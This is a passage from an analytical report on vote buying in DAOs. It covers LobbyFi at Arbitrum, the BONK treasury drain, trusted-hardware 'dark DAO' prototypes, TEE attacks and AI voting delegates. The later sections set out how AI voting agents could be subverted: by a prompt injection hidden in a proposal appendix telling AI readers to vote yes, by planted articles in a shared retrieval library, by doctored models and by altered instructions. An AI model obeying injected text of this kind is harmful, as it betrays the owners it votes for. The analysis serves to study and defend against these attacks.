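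Delegates also proposed limits short of a ban. One, in *DAO Discussion*, would cap the votes that any one voter could give a candidate, perhaps at 10 million. The tally suggests that LobbyFi could still have decided a five-seat race under this cap, though the cap's supporters thought otherwise. With 10 million bought votes, Schiarizzi would still have had about 17 million and finished fourth, unless the votes above the cap had gone to a rival. LobbyFi could also have split its votes between several addresses.

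Another idea was to pay holders to delegate to someone else. LobbyFi's holders had earned only about 0.2% in the quarter, so matching that would be cheap. But the DAO couldn't easily pay only those who were tempted to sell. Members had delegated about 364 million ARB, and rewarding all of them at 1% a year would cost some $1.2 million at the April price, while the sale it had to compete with was for $10,000. The reward might still be worth paying if it persuaded holders who didn't delegate at all to start.

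Large proposals were in less danger than elections. By an estimate that Colebrander and Nave cite, an attacker would need about 200 million ARB to force through a hostile proposal, but could find only around 75 million to rent or borrow. Most DAO votes are not close, but an election with several seats easily can be, because the last winner may finish only slightly ahead of the first loser.

Arbitrum did change one rule. Its Responsible Voting Policy had let candidates in the committee election give themselves no more than a third of their own votes, and no more than they gave any other candidate. Candidates couldn't buy LobbyFi's votes and obey the policy, because LobbyFi sold its bloc as votes for a single candidate, but they could evade the policy by sending money to a new address and buying votes from there. Entropy concluded that nobody could enforce the policy any longer and proposed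 dropping it, which would also lift the limits on candidates who weren't buying votes. In July 2025, 90.8% of the voting power cast supported the change, and almost all the rest abstained.

### blockful's purchase

Later in 2025, the market extended to elections for the Security Council. The council's twelve members can upgrade Arbitrum's software in an emergency and veto dangerous proposals, but only if nine of them sign. One hostile member can therefore do little, but four could block an emergency fix.

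blockful, a company that studies attacks on DAO voting, stood for the council and bought LobbyFi's votes for itself. It announced the purchase at once in blockful's *Governance Security*, called it a stress test, and said that it would resign by default if it won. A delegate who asked about reimbursement put the price at 1.4 ETH, a few thousand dollars, and blockful didn't dispute the figure.

blockful didn't win any of the six open seats. By Entropy's account, delegates who hadn't yet used all their voting power pushed it out of the top six. Votes weren't encrypted, so everyone could follow the count. But voters couldn't change a vote once cast, so only those with voting power left could respond. blockful had also announced its purchase while voting was still open, whereas a real attacker could have waited until just before the close.

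Afterwards, blockful estimated that guaranteeing a seat would take about 30 million ARB, which would cost $8.5 million to buy. LobbyFi's bloc in the spring election would have supplied nearly two-thirds of those votes. The 1.4 ETH purchase shows that a renter might get a large part of them for far less. The rest would have to come from supporters or from other sellers, whose prices are unknown.

Entropy objected that blockful had turned a known, theoretical risk into a real one during a live election and then used the result to argue for more research. It said it had no objection to vote-buying services as such. It warned that rewarding blockful's conduct would teach others to cause emergencies to gain influence. A win could have made Arbitrum look captured, and even a prompt resignation would have left the council a member short or forced it to change its signers. Entropy also said that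 blockful had promised to resign only under pressure.

blockful replied that the promise was in its first post, published minutes after the purchase. It said it had raised the risk with the Foundation months earlier, had applied to the DAO for a grant without success, and had written to Entropy without getting an answer. Several delegates supported the test, and one wanted blockful to keep the seat if it won. The purchase did establish that LobbyFi would sell votes for one of Arbitrum's most sensitive posts, which its policy of listing only safe proposals had left in doubt. It is harder to say that finding this out required a bid for the seat itself.

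### Rules for 2026 and the law

Arbitrum Gaming Ventures, which the DAO created to invest in games, proposed a more limited safeguard for its 2026 council elections. Under the plan, a candidate who would have lost without votes from a vote-buying platform must face a second vote of the whole DAO. If the members decline to confirm the result, the next eligible candidate gets the seat. Candidates who would have won anyway keep their seats, even if someone bought votes for them.

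This would thwart a rival who bought votes to discredit a likely winner. But the test works only for sales that people can identify. It also requires estimating what the result would have been without the purchase, which is difficult when the purchase led other voters to change their votes.

When the OpCo oversight committee was up for election again in July 2026, the published rules for candidates contained nothing about bought votes. In *Oversight and Transparency Committee (OAT)* (2026), one candidate says he gave himself 50% of his votes, which the old policy would have forbidden. He also calls the margin for the third seat tiny, so a bloc the size of LobbyFi's in 2025 could easily have decided it. Delegates who explained their choices there discussed the candidates' skills and independence. It isn't clear how much business LobbyFi still does at Arbitrum.

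The law doesn't settle the matter either, though company law is more tolerant of vote buying than election law is. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the Court of Chancery held in *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982) that paying a shareholder for a vote isn't automatically illegal. Courts examine the fairness of such deals closely and can cancel one if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise the other shareholders. New York's company statute generally forbids shareholders to sell their votes.

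Courts have said much less about DAO members. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that Lido, a large DAO, is a general partnership. Partners owe each other a duty of loyalty, so a member who sold votes for a proposal that harmed the others might be liable. A delegate who secretly took a bribe would be easier to accuse than an owner who openly rented out her own votes.

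### The BONK theft: acquiring the tokens instead

An attacker who can afford the tokens doesn't need a vote market. Warminsky reports in *Attackers vote themselves $20 million in BONK cryptocurrency* that one such attacker used a vote in July 2026 to take about $20 million from the DAO behind BONK, a dog-themed joke currency.

The proposal appeared on 30 June, labelled as a new voting model, but it contained an instruction to send 4.4 trillion BONK, nearly the whole treasury, to an unfamiliar wallet. It needed yes votes from 1% of all BONK to pass. A second wallet accumulated slightly more than that, 882 billion tokens, and voted yes on 6 July. There were only six other voters, according to Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*. The DAO had set no delay between the result and the payment, so the money left as soon as voting closed.

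Accounts of the cost differ. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) values the voting tokens at $4.09 million, while Halborn's *Explained* (2026) says the attacker spent $4.4 million on two exchanges. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* reports that Chainalysis, a firm that traces blockchain payments, put the purchases at $8 million and said the attacker also used borrowed tokens. The voting wallet began selling about an hour after the theft. BONK's price fell by about 7% that day, so the attacker probably recovered most of the money spent on votes.

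Buying tokens outright can also be cheap when they have lost most of their value. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attacker who spent $20,200 on a declining blockchain's tokens. The tokens carried enough votes to take over two applications that held $9.5 million. The attacker got away with $1.8 million before the network's operators halted it.

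Closer attention to proposals might have saved BONK. Earlier in 2026, someone proposed replacing the software of a dormant fund on the Reserve platform with unverified code. Hypernative, which sells monitoring software, says its system alerted the developers as soon as the proposal appeared. They warned the token holders, who gathered enough votes against it that the attacker gave up within 24 hours. AI delegates that read every proposal could do the same. At BONK, delegates casting votes on behalf of a little over 1% of the tokens could probably have defeated the transfer, provided nobody had bribed them first.

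The BONK attacker needed millions of dollars for a few days and risked a fall in the token's price. Renting the same voting power at the rate hitmonlee.eth paid would have cost about $6,000. LobbyFi's policy would have been to refuse to sell votes for that proposal and to vote against it, but software that buys votes in secret would have no staff to refuse.

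## The dark DAO prototype: buying votes through trusted hardware

At Arbitrum, anyone could see that hitmonlee.eth had bought votes and how many votes LobbyFi had to sell. A dark DAO, as Hacking Distributed described it in 2018, would hide both. Vote sellers would run special wallets inside TEEs, and a network of other TEEs would enrol them, add up their tokens and pay them. Because the TEEs would keep all this secret, perhaps nobody, not even the person who started the scheme, could find out how many people had joined, how much money backed it or what would trigger it.

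Such a cartel could enrol members secretly until they held, say, 10% of a DAO's tokens, and only then start voting. If it never reached the threshold, outsiders wouldn't learn that anyone had tried. It might not need a briber, because members could bet that a token's price would fall, vote together for a proposal that lowered it, and share the profit.

Secrecy would also make a dark DAO useful for spreading doubt about votes. Someone who expected to lose a vote could buy votes for the other side and then expose the purchase to discredit the result. Austgen and colleagues add that a dark DAO's operators could publish a proof that holders of at least 10% of the tokens had joined, and keep everything else hidden. Voters would then have reason to distrust every close vote, even if the dark DAO had not interfered in it.

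In 2018 the dark DAO was only a design. It relied on SGX, Intel's TEE, and Intel would have had to license the software, which it was unlikely to do for a vote-buying program. Five years later Austgen and colleagues built a working version out of smart contracts on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain whose computers run every contract inside a TEE. Contracts on Sapphire can keep a private key, unlike contracts on Ethereum, whose data every computer on the network can read. Sapphire also runs programs written for Ethereum, so the researchers could use Ethereum's usual programming language and needed no special knowledge of the hardware.

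### A sale, step by step

Austgen and colleagues define a dark DAO by three properties. Opacity means nobody looking at the blockchain can tell a participant from any other voter. Fair exchange means the seller gets her money if and only if the buyer gets the use of her vote that he paid for. Bounded scope means the seller gives up only that vote and any costs she agreed to, so she can still spend her money and vote as she likes in other elections.

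Fair exchange and bounded scope are hard to combine. The prototype targets Snapshot, which lets voters change their votes until the poll closes, so a buyer can be certain of a vote only by controlling the voter's key. But anyone who controls that key can also empty the voter's account. Key encumbrance solves this by keeping the key from both the buyer and the voter.

Maria starts by requesting a new key from a wallet contract on Sapphire. The contract generates the key inside the TEE, and she never sees it. She can't use her old key because nobody could be sure she hadn't kept a copy. She moves her DAO tokens to the new address and controls that address through an ordinary account she already has. When she wants to send tokens, for example, she uses that account to have the wallet sign the transfer.

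She then enrols the wallet in an encumbrance policy, a second contract that governs every message the wallet signs for Snapshot. For each proposal, she can either unlock her own right to vote or hand that right to a third contract, the dark DAO. If she hands it over, the wallet will no longer sign her votes on that proposal.

Victor registers an offer with the dark DAO, naming the vote he wants and the price, and deposits the money. When Maria accepts, the software checks that the wallet is hers, that she hasn't already sold or signed a vote on the proposal, and that the deposit covers her payment. It then records the sale and sets her money aside for her to collect. Victor can now have Maria's wallet sign a yes vote with her key, but nothing else. He can submit that vote to Snapshot, where it looks like any other.

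At October 2023 prices, Maria's four transactions on Sapphire cost a third of a cent in total. She creates and enrolls her account only once, so each later sale costs her about an eighth of a cent. If Victor bought votes from 10,000 new sellers at 10 cents each, he would pay them $1,000, and their fees would come to about $33. He paid less than a cent to deploy the dark DAO contract for a proposal.

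Maria could try to cheat by signing a no vote before she enrols, selling her yes vote, and submitting the no vote just before the poll closes. Snapshot makes this difficult because each vote must contain a fingerprint of the proposal, which depends on its exact wording and creation time, so she can't sign a vote on a proposal that doesn't exist yet. The policy can therefore restrict her votes on proposals that appear after she enrols. If votes had a predictable form, such as "vote for Alice", the policy would have to apply from the moment the wallet was created, or the wallet would have to keep a record of everything it had ever signed.

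Victor therefore has to recruit sellers early. Snapshot also usually counts the tokens an address held when the proposal appeared, so Maria's tokens must already be at the new address by then. Victor can make his offer at the last minute, but only to people who have already set up their wallets.

Fair exchange also doesn't protect Victor from third parties. Snapshot lets members who have delegated their votes overrule their delegate. If a delegate sold his vote through a dark DAO, the members he represents could overrule it, but the public record wouldn't show them that he had sold it. The same would apply to an AI delegate if the company running it had created its key in such a wallet.

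The researchers also describe more elaborate bribes. A dark DAO could pay only if the briber's side wins, or keep bribing voters across several elections until a particular person sits on the committee that hands out a DAO's money. It could also pay vote sellers to recruit others. Pivotal bribes cost almost nothing if enough voters accept them, but the main practical difficulty is coordinating so many people. A dark DAO would help with that.

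### Dark DAO Lite

Selling a vote this way takes some technical skill, because Maria has to set up the wallet, manage her money through it and find offers. Austgen and colleagues therefore built a second version, Dark DAO Lite, which she can join by buying a token on an ordinary exchange.

Dark DAO Lite separates owning a DAO token from voting with it. A depositor sends DAO tokens to an address whose key only the Sapphire contract holds, and receives the same number of "DD tokens" on Ethereum. Each DD token gives its holder a claim on one DAO token and a share of the bribes. The contract pools the votes. When the DAO publishes a proposal, a briber can start an auction for the pool, and the highest bidder gets signed votes from every account in it, with no action needed from DD token holders.

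In the CarbonVote contract, a VOTECOIN was also a tradeable claim on a deposit, but it committed the deposit to one answer in one poll. Dark DAO Lite is closer to LobbyFi because it sells its votes separately for each proposal, but it has no staff to screen the proposals. Even if a proposal would empty the treasury, the auction contract would sell votes for it to the highest bidder.

DD tokens should cost about as much as DAO tokens or slightly more, since holders can exchange them back and also collect bribes. A member who never votes would therefore do better with DD tokens. Converting her DAO tokens herself would cost about $4.16, and converting them back another $3.63, nearly all in Ethereum fees. It also takes some technical knowledge, so the researchers expected traders to do it and sell the DD tokens on exchanges. As a group, holders may lose more than they gain from the bribes, because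 their DD tokens also lose value if the winning bidder damages the DAO. But one small holder can't prevent that damage by refusing DD tokens.

The convenience reduces secrecy. Anyone can look up how many DD tokens exist, which reveals how many votes are for sale. The deposit addresses look ordinary at first, but someone who exchanges DD tokens for DAO tokens sees which address the DAO tokens come from, and that address may hold another person's deposit.

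An investigator could exploit this to learn which addresses are in the pool. If the contract returned the newest deposits first, he could deposit one token, wait for someone else to deposit one, and then redeem his own. The contract would pay him from the other depositor's address, and he could repeat the process with the next depositor. The prototype makes this harder by returning the oldest deposits first, and a compulsory waiting period would force him to tie up more money.

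The auctions also leak addresses, because the winner receives a signed vote from every account. The prototype doesn't check that the proposal exists, so an investigator could hold an auction for votes on an imaginary proposal, probably win it cheaply, and obtain the whole list. A DAO with the list could refuse to count votes from those addresses. Austgen and colleagues mention an approach that would keep the addresses private but didn't build it.

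### Beating quadratic voting

Some communities try to limit the power of large holders with quadratic voting, in which a voter's weight is the square root of the number of tokens they hold. A very large holder, or "whale", with 256 tokens has a weight of 16, while someone with 4 tokens has a weight of 2. The whale holds 64 times as many tokens but has only 8 times the voting weight.

The rule fails if the whale can open more accounts. Dividing the same 256 tokens equally among them gives these results:

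| Accounts | Tokens in each | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 64 | 4 | 2 | 128 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 256 |

Quadratic voting therefore needs an identity check that limits each person to one account. The whale could still lend tokens to other people and ask them to vote as he wishes, but they might keep the tokens or vote differently.

A dark DAO removes both risks, because it can restrict how a wallet spends tokens as well as how it votes. In Austgen and colleagues' example, the whale keeps 4 tokens and places 4 with each of 63 real people who have passed the identity check. Their wallets vote as the whale directs and then return the tokens. This raises his voting weight from 16 to 128, which would take 16,384 tokens in a single account.

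The whale has to pay 63 people, but he gets his tokens back. If those people also sell him the votes from their own tokens, he gains more than the table shows. An identity check can confirm that 64 different people own the accounts, but not that each of them decides how to vote.

### What investigators could find out

A dark DAO is untraceable only in the sense that a sold vote looks the same as an honest one in the public record of votes and transfers. Someone looking for sellers can still use other sources.

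Bribers in the prototype's market have to publish their offers so that vote sellers can find them, and the total on offer is the most they can spend. The prototype therefore reveals more about their budget than the 2018 design, which could keep it secret.

An investigator could also pose as a briber. He would learn the addresses of the people who sold to him and how many votes each had sold, but nothing about the people who sold to Victor, and he would have to pay for the votes. The DAO could ban the addresses he found, though their owners could move their tokens to new ones. Austgen and colleagues point out that the investigator would also be subsidising the trade by giving vote sellers another customer. Victor couldn't use the votes the investigator bought, though.

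Even this method might stop working if a TEE submitted the votes to Snapshot itself, because buyers would never see the sellers' addresses. Sapphire's contracts couldn't easily do this because they don't directly support secure connections to websites, but other TEE systems can.

Sapphire hides what a contract computes, but anyone can see which account sent a transaction and which contract received it. If Maria controls her wallet from an account that people know is hers, her transactions with the vote-buying contracts will expose her. Someone watching the network could also compare when messages reach Sapphire with when votes appear on Snapshot, though random delays would make the two harder to match. The researchers left such clues out of their security analysis, so their claim of secrecy covers only the design of the contracts. They also assumed that the TEE works perfectly.

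### Attacks on the chips

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that extracted secrets from TEEs in server processors. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on older machines, while TEE.fail worked on newer Intel and AMD ones.

A server TEE encrypts everything it writes to the computer's main memory. But according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), current designs produce the same encrypted text whenever they write the same data to the same place. Somebody watching the memory can therefore recognise repetitions, even though they can't read the data directly. Intel explains that the WireTap team used these repetitions to build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their contents.

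Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, watched the memory through an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They built it for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron, although an earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They then watched an Intel processor sign an attestation. To produce a signature, the program looks up a series of numbers in a table, and the private key determines which ones. The researchers could work out the key by recognising the encrypted entries.

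With that key, they could make any computer appear to be a genuine TEE running whatever program they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. WireTap took up to 45 minutes. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret, a network for private smart contracts, and the network then sent them the secret its members share. SecurityWeek reports that they also extracted keys protecting contract data on Secret and on a similar network, Phala. Chuang and colleagues later obtained Secret's master key by reading a key from the memory of one participating machine, without forging anything.

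The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this kind remain outside what its TEEs are meant to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair existing processors with a software update, because the weakness is in the encryption hardware.

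*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software, so the attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine. The attack extracts the root secret behind the keys the processor uses to sign its attestations. AMD introduced those keys to tie an attestation to the version of the processor's internal software, so that users could tell whether a machine was up to date. The attack applies to the first generation of AMD processors with this type of TEE.

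If sellers can forge attestations, vote buyers again can't be sure of getting the votes they pay for. In the 2018 design, the seller runs the wallet on her own machine, and the attestation proves that she can't vote any other way. If she can forge it, she can keep a copy of her key, take the money and vote as she likes. Spending $1,000 on equipment to cheat on a 10-cent bribe wouldn't be worthwhile, but it might be for a large holder or for someone who sold doctored wallets to many voters. In the 2023 prototype, the keys are on Sapphire's machines, so Maria would need to attack one of those or get help from someone who ran one.

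Sellers risk much more than buyers do. A thief who extracted Maria's key could take every token at her address, even though she might have sold her vote for a few cents. A break could also reveal that she took part, possibly years later if someone had kept the encrypted records.

The attacks also leave the operators of a dark DAO with a difficult choice about where to run it. If anyone can join the network with their own machine, an investigator can join too and attack that machine at home. WireTap recommended that networks stop trusting machines from unknown operators for this reason. Guards and locked doors make the attack much harder in a large data centre, and Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE networks have begun checking where their machines are. But a dark DAO in a commercial data centre depends on a company that has to obey the courts. The Ritual engineer's essay also points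 out that adding operators in different countries makes a TEE network's results more reliable but its secrets less safe, since any operator who holds a secret can leak it.

None of these attacks targeted the prototype or Sapphire. Oasis says that WireTap and Battering RAM didn't affect its network, partly because the network doesn't give every machine constant access to all the keys. According to *TEE Anchor*, an older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Flashbots, which runs a TEE-based system for assembling Ethereum's blocks, says that the TEE.fail team attacked a laboratory copy of its system that didn't represent the real system's security. The attacks therefore make a dark DAO riskier for everyone in it, but they don't rule one out.

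### Liquefaction: renting out whole accounts

A private key controls more than a vote. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier prototype's idea to a wallet whose owner can rent out any part of an account. Like the prototype, the wallet runs on Sapphire.

The wallet's main rule is that only one party controls a given asset at a time. Suppose Maria's account holds 15 ether and some DAO tokens. She could let Bob spend 10 ether over the next week, keep the other 5, and give Victor her vote on one proposal. She can't take any of these rights back early or sell the same vote to a second briber. Bob and Victor don't learn of each other's arrangements from the wallet, and Maria sees only what they do with their rights on the public blockchain.

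When Victor buys the vote, the software checks the seller's voting power, transfers the right to vote and reserves her payment in a single step, so if any part fails, none of it takes effect.

Renting in this way undermines any system that treats an address as a person. Soulbound tokens, for example, are supposed to work like diplomas or membership cards, so their owners can't transfer them. Flashbots had issued such tokens to its employees and agreed to send one to an address with an encumbered key. The researchers could have upgraded that wallet to rent out the token, and the public record would have looked normal because the token would never have left its address. They gave the key to a real employee instead.

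A more serious case is an account that several people control together. DAOs often keep their money in an account that pays out only if enough keyholders sign, and Arbitrum's Security Council works in a similar way. A keyholder who wants to steal the money has to find accomplices, and asking the wrong person would expose him. With Liquefaction, each keyholder could secretly register with a contract as willing to take part. If enough of them did, the contract would combine their signatures and carry out the theft. If not, nobody would learn who had volunteered. A group of delegates could presumably arrange a block of votes in the same way, without approaching one another.

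The same secrecy has honest uses. In 2021 a group called ConstitutionDAO raised more than $40 million to bid for an early copy of the US Constitution. It narrowly lost the auction, partly because its rivals could see how much money it had. With Liquefaction, the donors could have kept the money in their own accounts and secretly given the DAO the right to spend it.

To stop one party from spending another's money, such a wallet waits for proof that each Ethereum transaction has gone through before it signs the next. The wait averaged more than 17 minutes at the strictest setting. Owners would also lose access to their accounts if Sapphire shut down permanently. The design therefore includes a backup in which a separate group of TEEs releases the keys to their owners if the system stops responding for a set period, such as a week.

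### Which DAOs are at risk

Austgen and colleagues expected dark DAOs to be most threatening to DAOs with widely dispersed voting power. Suppose a proposal needs half of all tokens to be sure of passing. If one group of like-minded members holds 40%, it has to buy only another 10%, and an outside briber can start by making a deal with that group. If the largest group holds 5%, it has to buy another 45% from many small holders. Small holders sell cheaply because their votes rarely matter, but the buyer still has to find them, pay them and make sure they vote as agreed. A dark DAO would automate most of that work.

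Their 2023 paper concluded that dark DAOs weren't yet a threat because a few large holders controlled most DAOs. That still seems true, judging by the figures from Rossello and colleagues and the single wallet behind most of LobbyFi's votes. A briber who can win by approaching a handful of people has little need for a secret organisation with thousands of members.

The researchers published the code for both projects, partly because people in the industry had dismissed the idea as theoretical. Before releasing *Liquefaction*, they privately warned Lido, Optimism and Arbitrum, the DAOs they considered most at risk. As a defence, they proposed complete-knowledge proofs, which let voters show that they have unrestricted access to their own keys.

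No dark DAO appears to have come to light since then. The vote buying that Colebrander and Nave examined in 2025 took place on open platforms such as LobbyFi. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a dark DAO that worked would leave little to find. But buyers have had little reason to hide while they could buy votes openly and cheaply. They would have more reason to use trusted hardware if DAOs banned open sales or refused to count bought votes.

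## How AI voting delegates are built and where a bribe could enter

A dark DAO buys votes from the people who control the voting keys. If an AI delegate casts the vote, the keys may belong to the company that runs the agent, and other people may be able to change the vote without the keys. Who those people are depends on the agent's design.

### What is running and what is planned

Event Horizon, the service that pools votes at Arbitrum, already has AI agents voting in real DAOs. It lists seven DAOs, including Optimism, Uniswap and Compound. When one of these DAOs publishes a proposal, Event Horizon copies it to its own Snapshot page, where each agent has one vote. Voting on the copy closes 24 hours before the real vote, and Event Horizon then casts all the pooled votes for the winning option.

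According to Event Horizon's *Technical specifications*, the agents share one language model, one library of documents and one set of tools. They differ only in a short text about each owner, which the software adds to the start of every prompt. This text contains a personality and whatever the owner has asked the agent to remember. The agents vote automatically and write a reason for each vote. An owner who disagrees can vote herself.

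The pool is sometimes almost unanimous. Event Horizon reported 160 votes for and one against a software upgrade at Scroll, another DAO. But the pool split 229 to 123, with 32 abstentions, in an October 2025 vote on pay for council members at Arbitrum Gaming Ventures, according to Goverland, an app that displays DAO votes. If 54 of the 229 had switched sides, the whole pool would have gone the other way. Neither count separates the votes that agents cast on their own from those that owners cast themselves.

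Nearly all of the pool's voting power at Arbitrum came from the DAO's treasury, which had lent it 7 million ARB in votes in 2024 to give small holders more say. After Event Horizon turned to AI agents, members voted in mid-2025 to cut the loan to 100,000 ARB. One delegate argues in *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* that the smaller amount would still produce useful data without swinging close votes. Event Horizon supported the cut. The pool was still active that December, when it cast 385 votes in a council election recorded in Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025). It isn't clear how much it votes now.

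The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has a more ambitious plan that would end in "digital twins" of individual members. Its *AI Governance Product Roadmap* begins with a dashboard that screens proposals for clarity, completeness and fit with NEAR's strategy. A delegate that votes based on those evaluations was due in early 2026, and users would later be able to copy it and personalise it with their own private data. A "manager" agent, due a few months later, would add and remove committee members but wouldn't make the committees' decisions. NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* also considered "archetypes", delegates that would each represent a cluster of like-minded members.

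The team has released an early version of the dashboard, but it is unclear whether the delegate exists beyond a prototype. House of Stake, the body through which NEAR's token holders vote, doesn't mention it in its plan for April to December 2026, and neither does NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap*. The AI team works separately from House of Stake, so it may not have dropped the idea. Demand could be a problem, since by March 2026 only 139 of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens to vote had delegated to anyone else. Rettig (2025) said in *H-AI-L to the Chief* that NEAR was building an "AI President", but that also remains an announcement.

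In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin proposed personal agents that would infer a user's views from her writings, vote accordingly, and ask her when unsure. This too is a design rather than a service people can use.

### What the DAO-AI study measured

In *DAO-AI*, researchers at Columbia University and IBM tested an AI voter on past decisions, without casting real votes. The agent starts from a link to a Snapshot proposal. Its software collects the proposal and the votes so far, scores forum comments for tone, analyses how voting has developed, and checks the price of the DAO's token and the amount of money deposited in its services. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, then chooses the option it judges best for the organisation's long-term growth and writes a justification.

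The researchers ran the agent on 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs and counted how often it chose the winning option. It did so 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average person who had voted at least five times. But most of these decisions were easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winning option received 60% or less, the agent chose it only 54.2% of the time. Among those with just two options, the agent's rate was 58.1%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

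The agent could see the running count, so it might simply have followed the leading option. When the researchers hid the count and the ongoing discussion, its agreement fell only slightly, to 91.7%, but it changed its choice on 134 proposals, about 4% of the total. A briber who paid for early votes or friendly forum comments might therefore win over some agents without approaching them.

The study also examined token prices afterwards. Depending on the type of proposal, they rose after 32% to 52% of the agent's choices and 46% to 48% of the DAOs' own. The agent usually chose what the DAO had chosen, so the two sets of figures were bound to be similar and are weak evidence of whether the agent's judgement was good.

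These results don't show that the agent would resist a bribe, because nobody offered it one or deliberately tried to mislead it. If an agent voted honestly on 3,380 proposals and sold its vote on the other three, its agreement rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, even if those three would have emptied a treasury. If a briber had bought enough votes to win, an agent that voted with him would even count as a match. High agreement shows that an agent can imitate ordinary voting, but bribery matters most in unusual or close votes.

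### One vote, from proposal to signature

Suppose Victor's firm wants a $200,000 grant from a DAO, and Maria has an agent like Event Horizon's that votes there.

The agent first receives the text of the proposal, which Victor wrote. He can describe the grant as routine maintenance, much as the BONK attacker labelled a theft as a new voting model. He can also hide an instruction in an appendix for any AI reading it to vote yes. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text.

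The software then retrieves background information. Event Horizon's agents can search scraped news, old proposals and the internet, and they may also receive the forum discussion. Victor could pay people to post praise in the forum. This would have been especially useful against the DAO-AI agent, because its software counted positive and negative comments. Event Horizon's agents share a library, so one planted article could reach all of them.

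A bribe could also enter through Maria's stated preferences. Victor could pay her to tell her agent to favour his firm, which is ordinary vote buying with an extra step. The operator stores her preferences, so one of its employees might also be able to change them without telling her. The writings that Buterin's agents would use are harder to alter, but if Maria has published them, Victor could give them to an agent of his own and test drafts of the proposal on it until it voted yes. Having Maria's agent ask her when it is unsure would help only if it flagged the proposal as doubtful, and Victor would write the proposal to look routine.

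The model combines all this material. Its provider could train it to favour certain proposals, though a large AI company has little reason to risk its business for a $200,000 grant. The operator could more easily switch to a doctored model, and owners might not notice.

The operator also writes the model's voting instructions. If these include favouring long-term growth, as they did in DAO-AI, Victor could pay the operator to add a line that counts spending on software maintenance as growth. Maria would then see a yes vote with a sensible written reason. She might disagree with it but would have no grounds to suspect a bribe.

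Event Horizon creates each agent's wallet and signs the agent's votes with the wallet's private key, so whoever controls those keys can sign a yes vote even if the model's output was no. Event Horizon also submits the pooled vote to the DAO.

These opportunities differ in how many votes they affect and what evidence they leave:

| Who takes a bribe or interferes | Votes affected | What might expose it |
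|---|---|---|
| Owner | Her own | A change in her stated preferences |
| Operator | All the agents it runs | A log of its instructions, if it keeps one and lets others see it |
| Model provider | Possibly every agent using the model, whoever runs it | Tests that compare it with other models |
| Proposal's author | Any agent that the text misleads | The proposal itself, which is public |
| Keyholder | Every vote the keys can sign | A vote that contradicts the agent's written reason |

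An operator could run the agent in a TEE and use remote attestation to show which program and instructions it was using. NEAR's planned delegate is a "shade agent", a type of agent designed to run this way. If the TEE also held the signing key and the hardware withstood attack, a dishonest employee would find it much harder to change the instructions or sign a different vote. But attestation doesn't show whether the proposal is honest or who paid for the forum comments.

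### Paying people and making offers to agents

If Victor pays the operator to change the agent's instructions, he is bribing a person. The model doesn't have to receive an offer, so its ability to resist one makes no difference. Contracts, outside audits and laws against bribery can help, because a person took the money and can be held responsible.

Victor could also bribe the agent itself by offering something it has been set to pursue. Suppose Maria has told her agent to vote for whatever earns her the most money, and Victor publishes a smart contract that pays $1 to every address that votes yes. Maria would get the dollar, so accepting the offer follows her instructions. Such an agent would also take the pivotal bribe in the earlier example with 101 voters. If all 101 owners had given their agents the same instruction, each would end up about $20 worse off.

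An agent set to promote the DAO's growth would have no reason to accept a dollar on Maria's behalf. Victor could instead promise to donate $50,000 to the treasury if his grant passes. That might be an honest concession, and members might welcome it. But an agent that gave too much weight to the donation could overlook that the DAO would still pay $150,000 for work it might not need.

Maria could tell her agent to ignore side payments. Experiments are needed to show how reliably a model follows such an instruction, and researchers have begun to test whether voting agents can be swayed. Prompt injection would remain a problem even if the agent followed the instruction, because it doesn't involve offering a payment.

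### One operator or 501 owners

In a DAO with 1,000 equal voters who all take part, a briber needs 501 votes for a majority. If each voter runs her own agent, he has to bribe 501 people. If a single operator controls all the agents, he has to bribe only that operator. If ten operators run 100 agents each, he has to bribe six of them.

Pools that vote as a bloc also reduce the number of voters Victor needs. If 600 of the voters belong to a pool like Event Horizon's, he can win with 301 of them, because the majority decides how the pool's other 299 votes are cast. Separate operators may offer less protection than they seem to if they all use one provider's model, since a fault in that model could affect them all.

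Bribing one operator isn't necessarily cheaper than bribing 501 voters. Suppose the proposal would cost each voter $500 and each has a 1% chance of being pivotal. A little over $5 each would be enough to bribe them, or about $2,500 in total. A single operator always decides the result, but it risks its business, not the $500,000 that the voters stand to lose. If it expects to earn $200,000 over the next few years and sees a 5% chance of being caught and losing all of that, it might ask for slightly more than $10,000.

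Victor may still prefer to bribe the operator because that deal is easier to keep secret. If each person he approaches has a 1% chance of exposing him, the chance that 501 people all stay quiet is about 0.7%. If he approaches only the operator, it is 99%. Even a dark DAO would risk exposure, because it would have to advertise for sellers.

### Would paying delegates keep them honest?

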